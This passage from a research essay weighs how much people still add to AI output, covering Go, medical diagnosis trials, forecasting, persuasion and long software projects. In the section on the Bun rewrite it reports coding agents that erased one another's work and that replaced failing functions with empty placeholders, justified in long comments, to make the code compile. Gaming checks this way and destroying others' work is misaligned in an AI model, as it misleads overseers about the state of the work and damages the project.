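Lantz makes this point about poker, where a player who sticks to the unbeatable strategy against a drunk tourist wins less money than they could. A person might notice that the tourist is drunk when the program has only the record of bets. Against another program playing the unbeatable strategy, no adviser could raise the average result above zero. As in checkers, C depends on both the team and its opponents.

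Luck makes the contribution slow to measure. Suppose a human-AI team plays the same AI alone and gains an average of 0.05 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. This would be a useful profit for a professional. If the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, the formula for the chess example, with the same power and significance level, gives

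n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 0.05² ≈ 314,000 hands.

At 200 hands an hour, the person would need almost 1,600 hours, or 39 weeks of full-time play. Testers can reduce the number of hands needed by dealing each hand twice with the two sides' cards swapped, which cancels some of the luck. If that halved the standard deviation, about 78,000 hands would be enough.

Luck also makes it harder for the person to become a good partner to the AI, because she can win or lose a hand whether or not she was right to override it. It can take her thousands of hands to get a reliable record of when her judgment was better, whereas a chess engine can often show a player her mistake within seconds.

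### Did people learn from the programs?

People can also improve by learning from a superhuman program, which raises the human score and may make them better at correcting the program.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for such learning in 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016.

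Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in their data contains. Before AlphaGo, novel moves lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.09 points. Novel moves were still slightly worse on average, but players had become much better at choosing them.

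There is good evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. The players improved little while they could see only AlphaGo's moves, but they improved after October 2017, when free programs let them explore alternatives and see how the program rated each one. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes a study in which players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to these programs, did not improve significantly. The same review reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

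The dispute is about what the players learned. Shin and colleagues' 2023 study covers only the first 60 of about 240 moves in a full game, because the earlier study had found that play improved only up to move 60. This suggests to tuesdaybornwhale that professionals had memorized the openings the programs usually play and got no better at the part of the game that usually decides it.

Shin and colleagues had argued that memorization couldn't explain all of the improvement. Play also improved among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just played a move KataGo wouldn't have chosen. It improved after move 20 as well, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence of moves not seen before in the data.

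These tests are less convincing in Go than they would be in chess because, as tuesdaybornwhale points out, Go players memorize patterns for one corner at a time. One of the blogger's own games reached a position at move 7 that was not in a database of 80,000 games, yet both players were still following memorized corner patterns at move 36. A reply that differs from KataGo's first choice can also come from memory, because early in the game ten or more moves are often nearly equal in value.

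This objection seems right about the tests, but the lack of visible progress later in the game may be misleading. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a move in one unsettled area of the board affects the others. These areas have been more interdependent in professional games since 2016 than in earlier ones, though the rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo. Professionals still make more errors as fights accumulate, while the strongest programs seem to keep their error rates low. If players now make errors of the same size in harder positions, they have improved in a way that a simple comparison with KataGo's moves would miss.

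Understanding a move rather than memorizing it makes no difference to a player's solo score, but it matters a great deal for what she can add to the program. A player who has memorized KataGo's openings plays better alone, but as KataGo's partner she mostly contributes knowledge it already has. In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, memorizing the openings raises both her strength and the correlation between her judgments and the machine's, so her contribution could even fall.

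In July 2026, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top player, won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points at the start. He had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, as Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported.

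Morse told Lantz that professionals win only about one game in ten against FineArt, another top program, with the same handicap, though they play those games casually and at a minute per move. In the third game Shin Jinseo gave up only about 7 of his 18 points, partly on purpose, to keep the position simple. He didn't use the ring attack. In the second game he filled a corner with a long, complicated sequence whose correct moves he had learned from KataGo's own analysis. Knowing them helped him against KataGo because it had to work the sequence out again at 20 seconds per move. If he were KataGo's partner, the same knowledge would only save it that time.

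Morse's disagreements with KataGo are more relevant to what people can add. He says that when he comments on his own championship games, he sometimes calls KataGo's recommended move an error and gives the move he thinks is correct. Researchers could check these claims by starting many games from each position, half with his move and half with KataGo's, and having a program with far more search play both sides. If his moves won more often, then ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee, a person could still improve KataGo's play in normal positions.

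## Do people still improve AI output on short professional tasks?

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people using AI for short professional tasks, but few can show whether the people improved the AI's work. Most compare people with AI to people without it, which measures how much the AI helps the person. Measuring the person's contribution also requires a score for the AI alone. In most of the experiments that report this score, the AI did better alone than with a person, though how much better depends a good deal on how the two worked together.

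### From image classifiers to chatbots

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each scored people alone, AI alone and a human-AI team. They converted each difference between average scores to Hedges' g because the experiments used different scales. Hedges' g is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If a team averages 76 points on a test, the AI averages 80 and the standard deviation is 10, g is about −0.4.

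On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The human contribution, C, always compares the team with the AI alone, which is an easier baseline to beat when the person is the stronger partner and the same baseline when the AI is. The average human contribution in these experiments was therefore somewhat higher than −0.23.

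The average also combines two opposite results. When the AI was the stronger partner, adding a person lowered the score (g = −0.54). When the person was stronger, the team outperformed the person alone (g = 0.46), so the human contribution was larger still. Both results appeared in one set of experiments with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, and the team scored 69 per cent, 4 points below the AI. People alone identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, and the team scored 90 per cent, 17 points above the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

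The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did slightly better (g = 0.19), but this could be chance because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be chance. Creative work may be easier to divide, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. Another possible reason is that the AI of the time was worse at creating things than at classifying them, so the person was more often the stronger partner.

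Most of these experiments used older systems that classify or predict, rather than chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 included a score for the AI alone. In those, human-AI teams again did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20.

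The two analyses share almost no experiments, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the loss didn't depend on the older technology. In the newer set, AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks and roughly matched them on creation tasks. This fits the view that creation tasks had an advantage partly because the person was a stronger partner there. The newer analysis still lags behind current AI because it includes only peer-reviewed papers. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

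### Doctors who could consult the AI

Medicine has the most detailed trials. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, participants listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one, and proposed next steps. Physicians graded the answers without knowing where they came from.

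The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians' contribution was −16 points. The 92 per cent figure comes from only 18 answers, three for each case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, treats the comparison as exploratory.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers then tried to improve how clinicians work with AI. They set up a version of GPT-4 to assess each case, compare its assessment with the clinician's, and summarise where the two agreed and disagreed. They tested it with 70 new clinicians on the same six cases. Clinicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85 per cent. Those who had to answer before seeing it scored 75 per cent at first and 82 per cent after revising their answers.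 The AI alone scored 87 per cent in the results section and 90 per cent in the abstract, and the difference between its score and either group's final score could be due to chance.

Two studies from 2026 used newer models and harder cases. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, on complex kidney cases. Clinicians in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then change their answers. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the clinician's top three.

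Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 42 orthopaedic physicians in China 40 cases of rare diseases. The physicians diagnosed all 40 alone and then again on the same day, after seeing answers from one of three AI models, each of which had scored 90 per cent. A second look may improve a diagnosis even without AI, so this design probably overstates how well physicians do with AI.

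| Trial | People alone | AI alone | Team | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | −16 points |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 87% | 85% | −2 points |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician answers first | 75% | 87% | 82% | −5 points |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 77% | 58% | −20 points |
| Li and colleagues, intermediate physicians | 42% | 90% | 69% | −21 points |
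| Li and colleagues, senior physicians | 59% | 90% | 83% | −7 points |

The AI helped the doctors in every trial, though the gain in the first was too small to distinguish from chance. The doctors didn't raise the AI's score in any of the trials. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten studies published by mid-2025 and concluded, more mildly, that human–AI teams did not always outperform AI alone.

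The senior orthopaedic physicians lowered the AI's score far less than the intermediate ones did, which fits the earlier finding that stronger partners do less harm. But the kidney specialists lowered it a great deal, even though they were experts.

### Doctors who edited the AI's answers

In these trials, the doctor wrote the answer with advice from the AI. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, included a test in which doctors started from the AI's answer and tried to improve it. This test is closer to the definition of superintelligence discussed here, because a doctor who has nothing to add can leave the text alone.

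HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI built with 262 doctors from 60 countries. A model's replies earn points for meeting specific criteria, about 48,000 in all, such as asking about an important symptom (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). Doctors who edited replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them, while doctors who wrote replies without AI scored lowest. With the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1, the doctors' versions were no longer significantly better than the AI's own, according to DHInsights.

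The human contribution therefore fell from clearly positive to about zero in seven months, on the same kind of task with the same scoring. In chess, this change took more than a decade after Deep Blue's victory.

The replies still had room for improvement. The best model, o3, scored 0.60 out of 1, so its replies missed many criteria that doctors had helped develop. Doctors as a group evidently knew things that the replies lacked, but an individual doctor editing a reply didn't add enough of them to measurably improve it. DeepMind's human-obsolescence definition requires that even a large group of people can't improve the result, so these models might well have failed that test.

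OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat replies to medical questions, so the format may favor the AI. A doctor might improve a reply in ways that matter to a patient but that the criteria don't reward.

### Forecasters with and without AI

Forecasting avoids arguments about grading because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Researchers usually measure error with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Multiplied by 100, that is 4, and on the same scale someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 25.

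*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared all three conditions in a pilot study with 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California. Participants worked in teams of three, but each made their own forecasts on ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Some teams could use one of four AI models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming later sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

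| Forecasters | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Prediction market | – | 3.5 |

The three assisted groups had an average error of about 13.5, weighted by group size, which is barely better than people without AI and far worse than AI alone. The people who used the AI to check a guess they had already made would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time.

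The nine people who reasoned with the AI did better than every model (the best two scored 4.6). This would mean that people with no special training in forecasting made a positive contribution, but the evidence is weak. Ming grouped people after seeing how they worked, and these nine could have come from as few as three teams. Each team also forecast only ten of the 30 questions that the AI models answered, so these teams may have drawn easier ones. The nine people's advantage over the average of the four models could also be due to chance (p = 0.06).

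A larger experiment, *AI-augmented predictions* (2025), shows that a good AI assistant helps people forecast, but not whether the assistant would have done better without them. It compared 991 people who used different assistants, including a control group with a weaker model. An assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made people 24 to 28 per cent more accurate, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

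The evidence that people are still useful is stronger for expert forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professionals beat a team of the best AI forecasting programs in all four quarterly contests that Metaculus held from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although their lead in one could have been due to chance. The professionals were ahead again in early 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Some professionals now use language models, so part of their lead may come from people and AI working together. The contests don't control which models the professionals use or how, so they can't measure the human contribution.

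The other main comparison points the opposite way. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss questions and update their answers. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that combining superforecasters with AI works best, which ForecastBench's old human scores can't test.

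There is one fairly clear case of people adding something. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the consensus of a prediction market, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than either alone. A formula combined them, so nobody had to decide when to trust the AI, and the human forecasts came from a whole market rather than one person.

### Persuasion without a human-AI team

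AI now outperforms experts at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to shift strangers' views on British policy. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another, people who had talked with AI gave Save the Children an average of almost 15 pence more from a £1 bonus than people who had talked with professional fundraisers.

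None of the experiments let people use AI while they were persuading. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human conversations. The experiments show that AI is better at this task than people working without it, but they don't test the second threshold. A debater who read the AI's draft, noticed that the other person had stopped listening, and told the AI to change the subject might do better than the AI alone.

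Adding a debater might not improve the AI's results, though. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost 4.2 points and only tied with debaters they had coached. If a debater rewrote every message at human speed and length, the team would probably lose about as much, and the debater's judgment would have to add more than 4.2 points to make up for it. Someone who only chose the AI's strategy before the conversation would avoid this loss. An experiment comparing the AI alone, the AI with a human editor, and the AI with a human strategist could measure both contributions.

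### Did the experiments give people a fair chance?

A negative contribution shows only that particular people, working in a particular way, made the AI's results worse. Researchers have proposed several reasons why such a result might not reflect what people can add. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial by Goh and colleagues didn't test any of these reasons.

The way people receive advice matters. Between the first two diagnosis trials, the team's score rose from 76 per cent to 82 or 85 per cent on the same cases. The team's gap with the AI alone shrank even more, but 5 points of that came from a lower score for the AI. The trials used different clinicians and graders, so the new way of working may not explain all of the improvement. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* also reports that the format of the AI's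 advice had a large effect in a radiology experiment. A standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, but either gain could be due to chance.

But a bad interface can't be the whole explanation. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients rather than diagnosing them, and a randomly chosen half could use ordinary ChatGPT. According to *Calibrated Reliance*, that half scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The custom system that Everett and colleagues built also had a flaw that could keep it from correcting clinicians' mistakes. When clinicians entered their answers first, its analysis seemed to follow theirs, even though it had been instructed to work independently.

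Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than presenting advice better. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better relative to their stronger partner when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. The earlier analysis included only three experiments that fixed the division of work in advance, too few to show a reliable gain.

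The effect of training is harder to assess. Physicians who used chatbots more than once a month scored 79 per cent with GPT-4 in the first trial, compared with 76 per cent for the others, both far below the AI's 92 per cent. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country where physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4 per cent with it and 42.6 per cent without it. That difference shows how much the AI helped trained doctors, but not how much the training contributed. In the persuasion study, the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved by only 1 point, which could be chance. They were learning to debate, though, and might have gained more from learning to direct the AI.

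The override formula implies that excess trust is a poor explanation for negative contributions. In the kidney trial, clinicians trusted GPT-5 too little. In 178 cases, the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but clinicians corrected only 85 of these answers. The 93 they left wrong are more than enough to explain the gap between them and GPT-5. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion.

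Some of this caution may come from the instructions. Li and colleagues warned their physicians that the AI's suggestions might be incomplete or wrong. The warning is sensible in a clinic, but a doctor couldn't tell from it that the AI is right nine times out of ten.

The choice of tasks is a more serious objection. In all four diagnosis trials, the cases were tidy written summaries. Doctors had already done much of the work by examining patients, ordering tests and recording what seemed relevant. The score for "AI alone" therefore includes a human contribution that the subtraction can't measure. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat people in only 33 per cent of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

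*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a test closer to ordinary practice, in which physicians held simulated consultations with or without live AI help. The right diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 75 per cent of consultations with AI help and 65 per cent of those without it. Because the AI's information depends on what the doctor asks, researchers would have to let the AI question the patient itself to test it alone.

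AI judges can't explain the general pattern, because it also appears in studies that didn't use them. HealthBench used GPT-4.1 to grade replies, including GPT-4.1's own, although OpenAI found that its grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades agreed with each other. In the diagnosis trials by Goh, Everett and Li, doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Forecasts were scored against actual events, and the audience decided the score in the persuasion study.

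Human graders and audiences can reward the wrong things. Goh and colleagues' grading gave no points for evidence that a physician left out, so a doctor who reached the right diagnosis in a few words could score lower than a thorough AI. In the persuasion study, conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. So an editor who improved the AI's output by deleting false claims might lower its score.

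### Where people still help

The remaining gains appear mostly where people are about as good as the AI and make different mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple rule for such cases. A person and an AI independently answer a yes-or-no question. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

This rule changes the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it. Suppose that each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and that their mistakes are independent. The rule corrects the AI when it is wrong and both people are right, and spoils its answer when it is right and both people are wrong. The human contribution is therefore

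C = (1 − m) × h² − m × (1 − h)².

If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and each person 80 per cent, C = 0.1 × 0.64 − 0.9 × 0.04 = +2.8 percentage points. So two people can each be clearly worse than the AI and still improve its results, without having to judge when to trust it. They stop helping once the AI is right about 94 per cent of the time. If each person were right only 60 per cent of the time, that limit would be about 69 per cent.

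Real people's mistakes are not independent, which makes the rule less useful. If the two people always gave the same answer, the rule would amount to following one of them, and C would fall to 80 − 90 = −10 points. Berger and colleagues tested the rule on existing data about skin cancer, faked videos, world events and criminal rearrest. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments. They also calculated that the rule can be more accurate than the AI alone, most easily when people and the AI are similarly accurate and seldom make the same mistakes.

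## Can human contribution be measured in projects that last months or years?

A diagnosis or a fast game of chess takes an hour or less, so researchers can repeat it hundreds of times, with and without a person involved. A long-horizon task, such as governing a country, building a railway or developing a drug, takes weeks, months or years, and nobody knows the result until late.

The human contribution is still the team's result minus the result of the same AI alone, but usually only the team's result exists. A city that plans a metro line with an AI and 40 engineers can't find out what the AI would have planned without the engineers.

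The AI may also be out of date before the result arrives. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects, and in October 2025 the best agent matched the human professional on 2.5 per cent of them. By November 2026, the figure for the newest model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* was 41.3 per cent. A two-year trial started with the best agent of October 2025 would still be running.

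### How small errors add up

Suppose a project has 50 steps, an AI does each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the project. If the mistakes are independent, the AI succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. An AI that scores 98 per cent on a test of single steps would therefore fail nearly two out of three such projects.

Now suppose a person checks each finished project once and repairs half of the failures. The success rate rises from 36.4 to 68.2 per cent, so one check contributes almost 32 points. If p is the chance of getting a step right, n the number of steps and r the share of failed projects she repairs, her contribution is

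C = r(1 − pⁿ).

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps | AI alone | With one check (r = 50%) | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 36.4% | 68.2% | +31.8 points |
| 99.9% | 50 | 95.1% | 97.6% | +2.4 points |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 36.8% | 68.4% | +31.6 points |

The last two rows describe the same AI. A tester who used only 50-step projects would find that people had little left to add, but on projects 20 times as long, people would contribute nearly as much as they did originally. A definition of superintelligence based on human contribution must therefore specify project length.

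Repairing half of the failed projects is harder than finding half of the mistakes. In the first row, about 42 per cent of the failed projects contain two or more mistakes, and the person has to find them all to repair the project. If she had an even chance of finding each mistake, the success rate would be 60.5 per cent instead of 68.2. The rate also depends on when she checks. It is only 48.4 per cent if the only check comes after step 25 and she repairs half of the projects that have failed by then.

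She may also spoil sound projects. If she spoils a share s of them, the formula becomes C = r(1 − pⁿ) − s × pⁿ. In the first row, so few projects are sound that she could spoil up to 87 per cent of them before she did more harm than good. In the second row, the limit is 2.6 per cent. As the AI gets better at projects of a given length, its reviewer therefore has to be more careful.

This model usually overstates how often an AI would fail on real projects, because many mistakes do limited damage and an AI can find some of its own. If it caught and fixed nine in ten of them, the 98 per cent in the first row would become 99.8 per cent, and it would complete about 90 per cent of projects without help. A second AI could also do the person's check. But the model understates the risk in one respect, because it treats all steps alike. A bridge project can fail because the AI chose the wrong site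 in step 1, even if it does the other 49 steps perfectly.

### Scoring a president, a chief executive and a laboratory head

In Altman's candidate definition, the AI competes with a person who has AI help at three jobs. To score any of these jobs, a tester has to choose an outcome, a time period and something to compare the result with.

| Job | A possible score | When the result is known | What the tester would have to compare |
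|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Growth in typical household income | Partly within four years; the effects of debts and treaties can take decades | The same country in the same years under someone else |
| Chief executive | Return to shareholders | Perhaps five to ten years | The same company in the same market under someone else |
| Laboratory head | Value of the laboratory's discoveries | Often decades | The same staff and budget under someone else |

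Who appears to have contributed more can depend on the period measured. Suppose a chief executive cuts research and maintenance, which raises annual profit by $100 million for three years and then lowers it by $200 million a year. Her total profit is $300 million higher than a more patient executive's after three years, but $100 million lower after five.

The comparison is even harder to get. A president's results depend on wars, epidemics and whatever the last president left behind, so a fair test would need two copies of the United States over the same years. Researchers can sometimes build a substitute for the missing copy from similar cases, which might work for chief executives because there are many large companies. If the United States alternated terms between an AI and a person with AI, ten terms would take 40 years, and both the country and the AI would have changed a lot by the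 end.

People in senior positions may also be most valuable on rare occasions. Suppose an AI runs a company, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that it makes a fatal decision that the human chair would stop. Without her, the company would have a 9.6 per cent chance of collapsing within five years. But about nine times out of ten, someone observing her over those years would see her do nothing useful and could reasonably conclude that the company should stop paying her.

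Small businesses are easier to study, because there are many of them and their results can be measured by profit within months. In 2025, Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and the shop lost money. People from the testing company Andon Labs restocked the shelves, so the AI did not work alone. There was also no second shop, for comparison, where a person advised the same model. That model is now several generations old, so the loss is poor evidence about current AI.

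Newer tests cover parts of running a business. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Anthropic reports scores of 53.9 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4 per cent for its own Claude Fable 5.2. But a company can carry out all its workflows correctly and still go bankrupt because nobody wants its product. To measure what people add to the whole job, researchers could have the same AI run 100 similar shops for a year and give human advisers to a random 50 of them. The results might not apply to major companies, whose heads make fewer decisions that recur every week and more that come up once in a decade.

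### What the benchmarks leave out

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 finished projects, such as product designs, architectural drawings and small games. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project. An agent receives the brief and the files, and three evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 meets this standard on 41.3 per cent of the projects, compared with 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

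Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the result, as when trying to raise a website's search ranking. They had good practical reasons, but these features are what make long work hard to test. The professionals also supplied the briefs for their own finished projects, so each brief contains what an agent needs to know, whereas in ordinary freelance work, finding out what the client wants can take several conversations and a rejected draft.

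The index can show that people could still improve an AI's results, even though nobody helps the agents. The standard for each project is the professional's own version, so that version always passes. If that professional joined Fable 5.2, had as much time as before, and could tell when the AI's version was inadequate, the team could pass on nearly every project. People could therefore add up to about 59 points to Fable 5.2's score. This reasoning stops working as the score approaches 100 per cent, because an AI that matched the professional on every project might still produce work that she could improve. The index would not measure that improvement, so it can't show that an AI has reached the point where people add nothing.

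Some of that contribution used to take very little effort. In the 2025 tests, evaluators found that 36 per cent of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted files. Anyone who opened the file would have noticed some of the failures, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a standard that depends more on a program's future. They ask whether a software project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would merge an AI's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works alone on one real problem in an open-source project. Its change must pass hidden tests and meet a maintainer's written criteria, which include breaking nothing else and following the project's conventions. On version 2.0, Anthropic reports scores of 49.1 per cent for Fable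 5.2 and 45.5 per cent for Opus 5.5.

Maintainers care about conventions because they will have to work with the code for years, but their judgment is still a prediction. A change that looks good today may make the next 50 changes harder, and a benchmark that ends at the merge decision can't measure that.

Neither benchmark tests a person helping the AI. Researchers could add this by having a professional spend an hour improving each AI submission, and spending the same amount of money on a second AI to improve another copy. Evaluators would then grade all the versions without knowing who had worked on them. The experiment would be affordable, and it would show whether an hour of a professional's time improves a project of a day or two more than the same money spent on extra computing.

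### Two very large rewrites

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says the agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, at a cost of about $165,000. He estimates three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

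He wrote little of the new code, but he made decisions that affected all of it. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the structure of the old program. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, had the agents try the method on three files, and monitored them for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself.

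Two of these changes show how much a short intervention can matter. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared files began running commands that set aside or erased one another's work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later, he asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, or translate into a form the computer could run. Some of them replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

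The record of what happened doesn't show whether that one rule saved the project or only saved a few days. Bun had a test suite with more than a million individual checks, and an empty function would have failed many of them. Without the rule, the agents might have discovered the placeholders a few days later and replaced them.

Much of the human contribution also came before the project started. Years of work on Bun had produced a program that showed what the new one should do and tests that could check it. The rewrite resembles the tidy cases in the diagnosis trials, where doctors had done much of the work before the AI began. Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which praises Sumner's method as well as the AI. Someone else with the same model and budget might have achieved much less.

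The score also depends on when it is measured. On 14 May, when Sumner merged the new code, it passed every test on every platform. By July, his team had found and fixed 19 errors that the translation had introduced. One occurred because a line that did useful work was inside a debugging check, and Rust removes such checks from the finished program. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

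GitHub's rewrite of the software behind Copilot, its coding assistant, took longer. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, describes how agents produced 800,000 lines of Rust, and argues that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Toub said the work took about $120,000 in AI use and roughly three weeks of his own time, spread over three and a half months. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

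GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026) writes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only "in a narrow sense", because Toub's colleagues connected the new software to other programs and reviewed the changes. No one read all 800,000 lines. The team replaced the old software piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes. Downie (2026) notes in *Making the migration affordable* that the existing tests ran against the new code throughout. For one part of the program, Toub ran 15 separate agent sessions, and somebody had to decide how to divide the work among them.

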